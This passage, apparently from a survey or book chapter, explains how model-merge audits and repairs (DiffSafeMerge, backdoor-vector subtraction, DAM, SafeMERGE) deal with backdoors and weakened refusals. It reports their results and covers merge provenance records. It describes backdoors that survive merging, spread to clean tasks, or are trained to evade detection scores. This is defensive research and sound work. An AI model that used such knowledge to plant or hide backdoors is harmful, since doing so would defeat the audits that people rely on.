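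A test can reveal only the behaviour it elicits. If a merged model responds harmfully to one in a hundred requests of some kind, a tester who tries 300 such requests has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. A backdoor is much harder to find by trial. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a million attempts would cover one millionth of them. Fixed-prompt tests also miss weaknesses that adaptive tests find, so a careful audit uses both, but it still cannot rule out a secret trigger.

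### Every possible merge or only the one in use

A collection of 100 checkpoints with the same base contains 4,950 pairs. With four merging methods and five coefficients for each method, those pairs give 99,000 possible merges if both components get the same coefficient. Running a fixed-prompt test with 400 requests on every merge would require 39.6 million replies. If the coefficients can differ, there are 495,000 possible merges. The collection also contains 161,700 groups of three.

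Adaptive tests require far more resources per model. Ma and colleagues ran the fixed-prompt test on all 120 of their merges but ran the automated search on only some of them.

A tester who can afford only a few coefficients has some reason to start in the middle of the range. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, consider a model whose weights lie a fraction α of the way from one fine-tuned model to another. Its internal features are usually close to the same blend of the two models' features, and the difference is at most

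α(1 − α) M |δ|² / 2

where δ is the difference between the two sets of weights and M is the greatest curvature along the path between them. The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 for an even merge and 0.09 for a merge in the ratio 10:90, so the even merge has almost three times as much room to behave unexpectedly. This is only an upper limit, and a particular uneven merge could still turn out worse.

Auditing only the merges that people intend to use avoids most of this work, because people make far fewer merges than are possible. Public hubs hold tens of thousands of merged models, and testing each of them once would take less work than testing every merge of the 100 checkpoints. A hub could run the test at upload, but this would miss merges that people make and use privately. Screening the components could also give a warning before anybody made the merge, while this test would give one only afterward.

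The person merging the models should hold back some test requests for the final version. Suppose an unsafe merge has a one in twenty chance of passing a test by luck. Someone who makes 20 unsafe merges with different coefficients has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes, if the results are independent. Testing that merge again with the held-back requests would probably show that it is unsafe.

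### How DiffSafeMerge looks for a bad contribution

A tester who has all the components can also undo the merge to see what each one contributes. *DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, the model predicts which part of the picture is noise. A backdoored diffusion model makes ordinary images unless someone adds a trigger to the starting noise, which makes it produce an image the attacker chose.

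The defender has the source checkpoints, a trusted copy of their common base and four or eight clean images, but does not know which source is compromised, if any, or what the trigger looks like. The defence has six steps:

1. Merge the sources in a trial ratio, and make a second copy that lacks one source's contribution to one block, which is a group of layers.
2. Give both copies the same noisy images and record how their predictions differ. This is the block's clean response.
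3. Repeat the comparison with stressed inputs, which contain an extra disturbance such as a patch or a texture, and subtract the clean response.
4. Do the same for every source and block, with the sources in the ratios 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25.
5. Give a block a high score if its response grows under stress and points in a similar direction at different ratios. Lower the score if removing the block makes the model worse at ordinary images.
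6. Shrink each contribution according to its score, using the strongest setting that raises the error on clean images by no more than 2 per cent.

If a source has the coefficient α and its block has a score a between 0 and 1, the new coefficient is

c = α(1 − ηa)

where η is the strength of the repair. Take two sources with coefficients of 0.5, scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for the same block, and η = 1. Their new coefficients are 0.1 and 0.4. These add up to only 0.5, and the base model's weights make up the rest. Scaling the coefficients back up to a total of 1 would give 0.2 and 0.8, which would strengthen the second source. If the scores were wrong and the second source had the backdoor, the repair would then have made the problem worse.

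### Most of the backdoors had already faded

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 merges, each combining two source models in equal shares, with a backdoor in one or both. With ordinary merging alone, the attack success rate was zero in 10 of the 14 cases, which is strong evidence of dilution. The rate was 0.2 per cent in one other case and between 48 and 100 per cent in the remaining three. After applying the defence, they recorded no successful attack in any of the 14 cases, each repeated three times.

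The table shows the four cases in which the backdoor survived ordinary merging. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits. FID measures how far images generated without the trigger are from real ones, so lower is better. The figures come from one of the three repetitions.

| Case | Ordinary merge, attack success (%) | Ordinary merge, FID | Repaired merge, attack success (%) | Repaired merge, FID |
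|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, attack built to survive merging, one bad source | 100 | 429 | 0 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, same attack, two bad sources | 100 | 434 | 0 | 60 |
| CelebA-HQ, same attack, two bad sources | 48 | 141 | 0 | 142 |
| CIFAR-10, another attack, two bad sources | 0.2 | 49 | 0 | 47 |

In the first two cases, the ordinary merge also made terrible images without any trigger, so anyone who looked at a few samples would have noticed something was wrong. The other CIFAR-10 merges had an FID of 46 to 49. The third case is more worrying because its image quality was within the normal range for that dataset.

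Repair can also damage a merged model that did not need it. In one CelebA-HQ merge whose backdoor had already faded, repair raised the FID from 248 to 340, which indicates worse image quality. The defender cannot repair only the merges that need it, because nobody knows in advance which those are. When both source models were clean, though, repair barely changed the image quality.

It is less clear whether the scoring itself removes the backdoors. On the second case in the table, Zhang and colleagues also shrank every block equally, without scores. The attack success rate again fell to zero, and the images were slightly better. Shrinking blocks chosen at random worked too, although the image quality varied. The researchers accept that their scoring may not be the only way to reach zero. Moving the merged model far enough towards a trusted base may remove this backdoor on its own, in which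 case the scores matter mainly for keeping useful abilities.

The result depended heavily on the strength of the repair. At half strength the attack still succeeded every time, at three quarters it succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time, and at full strength it never did. The result was just as sensitive to other settings. Using 16 clean images instead of eight brought the attack's success rate back to 100 per cent, and so did using only two of the four kinds of disturbance. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot check which settings work. The researchers had also used this case, along with one other, to tune the method, so an unfamiliar attack could be harder to stop. They also tested a backdoor trained specifically to get a low score, and that attack never succeeded either.

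The defence runs in a reasonable time for a single merge. It took an average of 958 seconds (about 16 minutes) on a graphics processor, though some cases took much longer. At that average, 99,000 merges would take one processor three years.

### What the diffusion experiments leave out

All the models generated images without a text prompt. An attack counted as successful if the output nearly matched one particular picture, which software can measure exactly. A language model can word a harmful answer in many ways, and a patch or a texture has no obvious equivalent in text. Zhang and colleagues did not test uneven merges, merges of more than two sources, or models that had simply lost their safeguards.

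They also did not test emergence, since every bad merge had at least one source with a complete backdoor. The comparison in the first step could in principle detect emergence, because removing a contribution also removes its interactions with the rest of the merge. In the example with the score xy, removing either component lowers the score from 1 to 0, although each scores 0 alone. The method would still miss the flaw if none of its disturbances activated it.

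### Subtracting a substitute backdoor

A simpler repair changes the merged weights directly. Pawlak and colleagues define a backdoor vector as the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model trained for the same task. A defender does not have the attacker's backdoor vector, but can make a substitute by training a model to respond to a simple trigger, such as a white square in the corner of an image. The defender then subtracts a fraction of the substitute from the merged weights.

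This helps only if the two backdoors changed the weights in similar ways. Suppose the attacker's vector is (3, 4) and the substitute is (4, 3). Subtracting half of the substitute leaves (1, 2.5), which reduces the length from 5 to about 2.7. If the substitute were (4, −3), the same subtraction would leave (1, 5.5), which is longer than the original. Pawlak and colleagues found that attacks built to survive merging tend to produce similar vectors, because they exploit weaknesses that the shared base model already has.

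Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones for the same task. On two sets of images, subtraction lowered the attack success rate from 27 to 17 per cent and from 84 to 65 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A larger subtraction lowered the rates to 11 and 51 per cent and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. Against a strengthened form of the attack, the smaller subtraction lowered the rate only from 97 to 89 per cent on one set and left it above 99 per cent on the other. They describe the method as a simple baseline for further work, not a final solution.

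Accuracy falls much more when the components have different tasks. Zhu, Hu and colleagues tested subtraction on merges of six image classifiers, each for a different task, and compared it with their own repair. They used one attack on a fully fine-tuned model and another on a LoRA adapter. Each cell shows the attack success rate on the target task, then the average accuracy, both in per cent.

| Repair | Full fine-tuning | LoRA adapter |
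|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 / 63.6 | 86.1 / 58.4 |
| Backdoor-vector subtraction | 64.2 / 42.9 | 8.6 / 38.8 |
| Their own repair | 0.5 / 58.7 | 3.8 / 54.5 |

Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points in both cases. Zhu, Hu and colleagues think this is because the weights that carry the backdoor also carry useful abilities, so a defender cannot subtract the backdoor without subtracting those abilities too.

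Their own repair trains an extra task vector to counteract the backdoor. The software first learns a pattern that, when added to an image, activates the merged model's suspicious features while leaving the image's normal features mostly unchanged. It then trains a model to classify images correctly despite the pattern, and blends this model's task vector into the merge. The training is also meant to make the repair work at many blending ratios, so the defender does not have to find the perfect one.

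An attacker who knew about the defence and tried to entangle the backdoor with normal features still succeeded only 2.4 per cent of the time. These results are much better than those from subtraction, but the defender needs a separate set of images (10,000 in these experiments) and some training, neither of which ordinary merging requires.

### Masking suspicious weights with DAM

A defender can also try to keep harmful weights out during the merge. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) use two masks, which are lists of weights to reset to their values in the base model. One covers weights where the tasks interfere with each other, and the other covers weights that seem connected to a backdoor. To find the backdoor-related weights without knowing the trigger, the software looks for a small change to the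 images that misleads the model, since a backdoored model tends to react to such a change much as it does to the real trigger. The software adjusts the two masks in turn until it reaches a compromise between accuracy and safety.

The method, called DAM, reduced the attack success rate only slightly. The table gives results in per cent for merges of six image classifiers, two of which had backdoors.

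| Model | Attack success, two affected tasks | Attack success, all six tasks | Accuracy, all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 93.1 | 53.8 | 71.5 |
| Most accurate earlier merging method | 70.8 | 37.7 | 85.9 |
| DAM | 64.5 | 35.8 | 85.2 |
| Six separate clean models | 33.2 | 24.8 | 91.2 |

The last row is the fairest target, because the trigger sometimes misleads even a clean model. Most of the improvement over simple averaging came from the earlier method, which was designed for accuracy, not safety. DAM lowered the attack success rate on the affected tasks by a further six points and lost less than one point of accuracy. It did better when four of the six models had backdoors, lowering the rate across all tasks from 44.8 to 36.1 per cent. On one affected task, classifying satellite images, the attack still succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in both experiments,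 compared with 24 per cent for the corresponding clean model.

Yang and colleagues also found that a backdoor can spread to tasks whose own models were clean. The clean model for reading house numbers gave the attacker's answer for 36 per cent of images with a trigger. After simple averaging with the other five models, the figure rose to 73 per cent. A tester who finds a backdoor in one component should therefore check all the merged model's tasks.

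### Restoring refusals with SafeMERGE

Repairs can also target flaws other than backdoors. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) deals with language models that refuse fewer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. It mixes in weights from a second model that has had extra safety training, whereas SubSafe-Merge removes part of a task vector.

The software works layer by layer. It subtracts an unaligned version of the model from the aligned version to get a safety direction for each layer, and then projects the layer's fine-tuning update onto that direction. If the cosine similarity between the update and its projection is below a threshold, the software replaces the fine-tuning update F with

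αF + (1 − α)S

where S is the safe model's update for the same layer. With α = 0.7, for example, a change of 10 in the fine-tuned model and 2 in the safe model gives 7.6. Layers above the threshold stay as they are.

Djuhera and colleagues tested this on four models fine-tuned for mathematics. Each cell shows the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe reply, followed by the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

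| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0 / 22.7 | 27.8 / 27.4 | 7.5 / 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3 / 73.8 | 28.3 / 78.2 | 8.8 / 78.5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2 / 58.4 | 25.3 / 70.1 | 8.2 / 72.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2 / 54.6 | 22.1 / 77.0 | 10.1 / 78.4 |

Three of the four repaired models were safer on this test than the originals, and all four kept nearly all of their new skill or improved on it. Leaving some layers alone seems to help. A rival method, RESTA, subtracts a harmful task vector from the whole model. On a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned for medical questions, 5.8 per cent of replies were unsafe after RESTA, compared with 8.1 per cent after SafeMERGE. But RESTA cut accuracy from 72.6 to 57.1 per cent, almost back to the level before fine-tuning, while SafeMERGE kept it at 72.2.

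Djuhera and colleagues used only fixed-prompt tests and deliberately left out attacks on the repaired models. The results therefore show that SafeMERGE restores ordinary refusals, but not whether those refusals withstand attempts to bypass them.

### Repairs for flaws that no component showed

All of these experiments began with a flaw in one of the components. The flaw was a backdoor in at least one source for DiffSafeMerge, subtraction, the extra task vector and DAM, and the loss of refusals in a single fine-tuned model for SafeMERGE.

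Some of the repairs might still work on a flaw that emerges from the merge. Subtraction and the extra task vector both act on the merged weights, so the defender doesn't need to know which source caused the flaw. But both are designed for backdoors. If two harmless components weakened each other's refusals, there would be no trigger for a substitute to imitate. SafeMERGE does address weakened refusals, but it checks the layers of one fine-tuned model, and each layer could pass even if the combination did not.

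*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested repairs on a backdoor that becomes active only after merging. The repairs weakened the backdoor but often failed on models merged with TIES. This backdoor was planted deliberately, and none of these studies repaired a harmful behaviour that arose by accident from two ordinary components.

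After any repair, the defender has to test the model again, for lost skills as well as for harm.

### What a record of a merge should contain

Anyone who finds a flaw in a merged model will want to know where the flaw came from. On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a model's parents in its model card, the description that accompanies the files, and can mark the model as a merge. MergeKit also saves a settings file beside the new weights that lists the sources, the method and the coefficients, so an uploader who leaves that file in place discloses most of how the model was made. But uploaders can omit all of this, and most do not name any parent.

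A complete record would let someone else repeat the arithmetic. It would need:

- A hash of each source and of the base, because an uploader can replace the files behind a name.
- The method and its settings, such as the share of changes that TIES keeps or the random seed for DARE.
- The coefficient of each source, and for LoRA adapters, whether the software averaged the products or the separate factors.
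- Any repair after the merge. DiffSafeMerge, for example, gives each source a different coefficient in each block, so one number per source no longer describes the result.

With such a record, an investigator can test each source for the flaw, then remake the merge without one of them and see whether the flaw disappears. This is the most direct way to tell whether the flaw came from a source or arose from the combination. If someone later finds a backdoor in a popular checkpoint, a hub can also find every recorded merge that used that checkpoint.

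A merge record resembles a small provenance graph, with the sources leading to the merged file. The operating system logs the events in a provenance graph automatically, whereas an uploader writes the merge record and can leave things out or lie. But a false merge record is easier to expose than a false log, because anyone with the sources can repeat the merge, while nobody can rerun a computer's past activity. In the earlier example with four weights, averaging the two components gives (14, 11, 12, 9.5). If the published weights differ from these by more than rounding error, the record is wrong or incomplete.

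Neither kind of record covers events from before the record began. A merge record, for example, can identify a source model exactly without showing what data its developer used.

SLEUTH gives each output the lowest trust level of any of its inputs, and a hub could do the same with merge records. But that rule would have marked all 14 merges Zhang and colleagues tested as untrusted, including the 10 in which the backdoor no longer worked. It would also mark a merge of trusted checkpoints as trusted, even if they became dangerous only in combination.
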